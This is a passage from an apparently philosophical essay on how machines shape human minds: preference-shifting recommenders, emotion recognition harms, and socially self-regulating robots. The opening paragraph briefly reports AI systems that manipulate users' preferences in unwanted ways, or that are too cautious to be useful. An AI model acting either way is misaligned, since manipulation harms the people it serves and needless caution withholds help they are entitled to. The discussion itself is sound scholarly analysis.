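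Carroll and colleagues found that planning over shorter periods can partly reduce unwanted influence. They also compared eight definitions of a machine's goal when people's preferences change. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or made the machine too cautious to be useful. For example, an app that served only Hana's original tastes could never introduce her to music she would be glad to have discovered. A parent faces the same difficulty, and Ron's father might well say that his son is happy as a cabinetmaker. But a parent usually has to live with the child's complaints, and other adults can tell the parent to stop pushing so hard.

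Machines may also affect the ideas people use to interpret themselves. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people who hear machines speak fluently may start to believe that human thought works like a language model, for example that speaking is just predicting the next word. If McGeer is right that people learn to live up to the way they describe themselves, such a belief could make them less inclined to answer for what they say. The change in belief is so far only a hypothesis, and the effect on behavior is a further guess.

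### Machines that read emotions

Emotion recognition systems infer what people feel from their faces, voices and bodies. Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini discusses them as a dilemma in the handbook edited by Zawidzki and Tison. Inaccurate systems can harm people by pressing them to conform to the systems' mistakes. *Don't go reading my emotions* (2025) warns of "emotional imperialism", in which a dominant group imposes its emotional norms on a marginalized group and treats that group's own norms as inferior. For example, a system trained on non-autistic people's guesses about faces would probably repeat their misreadings of autistic people. An autistic employee might then have to imitate her colleagues' expressions to satisfy the system.

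Prégent (2026), in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies*, argues that even a perfectly accurate system would do harm. Suppose a man apologizes to his sister while he is still irritated with her, using a soft voice and lowered eyes to show that he means to get over it. If a device reveals his irritation, she may reject the apology even though his commitment is sincere. Similarly, a nurse's calm voice may stop reassuring a patient who can see a readout of the nurse's anxiety.

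In Prégent's view, expressions like these report feelings but also commit a person to a stance before all of the person's feelings match it, and other people have to make some allowance for that. Prégent doesn't call this mindshaping, but it is close to McGeer's view that people often make up their minds by saying what they think and then living up to it. A machine that treats the man's momentary irritation as the truth about him would be right that he is irritated, but it would make it harder for him to become what he said he was.

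One objection is that people would adapt. Patients already know that nurses get anxious, and a sister who saw many such readouts might learn that irritation and remorse often go together. Prégent replies that new customs might emerge but wouldn't provide the same goods, because an apology that had to pass a test of feeling could no longer commit someone to a stance in advance. This seems right if people let the readout settle whether someone is sincere, but less convincing if they learn to treat it as one more piece of evidence, as they already treat a blush. Prégent's proposed regulations address the first case by keeping emotional data out of performance reviews, disciplinary hearings and other judgments of sincerity, though Prégent accepts that closer scrutiny may be justified in a few high-stakes settings.

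### Shaping the machine itself

If the trouble with machines is that they observe the practice without belonging to it, people could try to make them part of it. Dorsch (2025) considers how people might shape the mind of a social robot. The robot would learn to represent psychological states, adjust its behavior as a society's norms changed, interpret itself, and know itself as an agent that answers to norms. Dorsch thinks such a robot could regulate itself in a way now typical only of humans, and could meet the criteria for moral and legal personhood.

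This would supply much of what cooperative inverse reinforcement learning leaves out. When the robot misread Harriet, it could offer an excuse, and when she asked for 90 paperclips, it could ask her why. But Dorsch urges caution. People would have to look after the welfare of a robot that knew itself in this way, which would use up care they already owe to other people, animals and the environment. Trying to make machines morally responsible could also destabilize people's current moral practices.

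The first drawback depends on whether a robot that regulates itself by norms would also have a welfare, meaning that things could go well or badly for it. A robot might apologize at the right moments and feel nothing, in which case it would need maintenance but not care. The second drawback doesn't depend on what the robot feels. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports experiments in which people who had dealt with an unfair algorithm were then less willing to punish an unfair person. The experiments included no fair algorithm for comparison, so dealing with any machine might have had the same effect. Either way, people became less willing to correct one another, and on McGeer's account that willingness is a large part of what keeps people intelligible.
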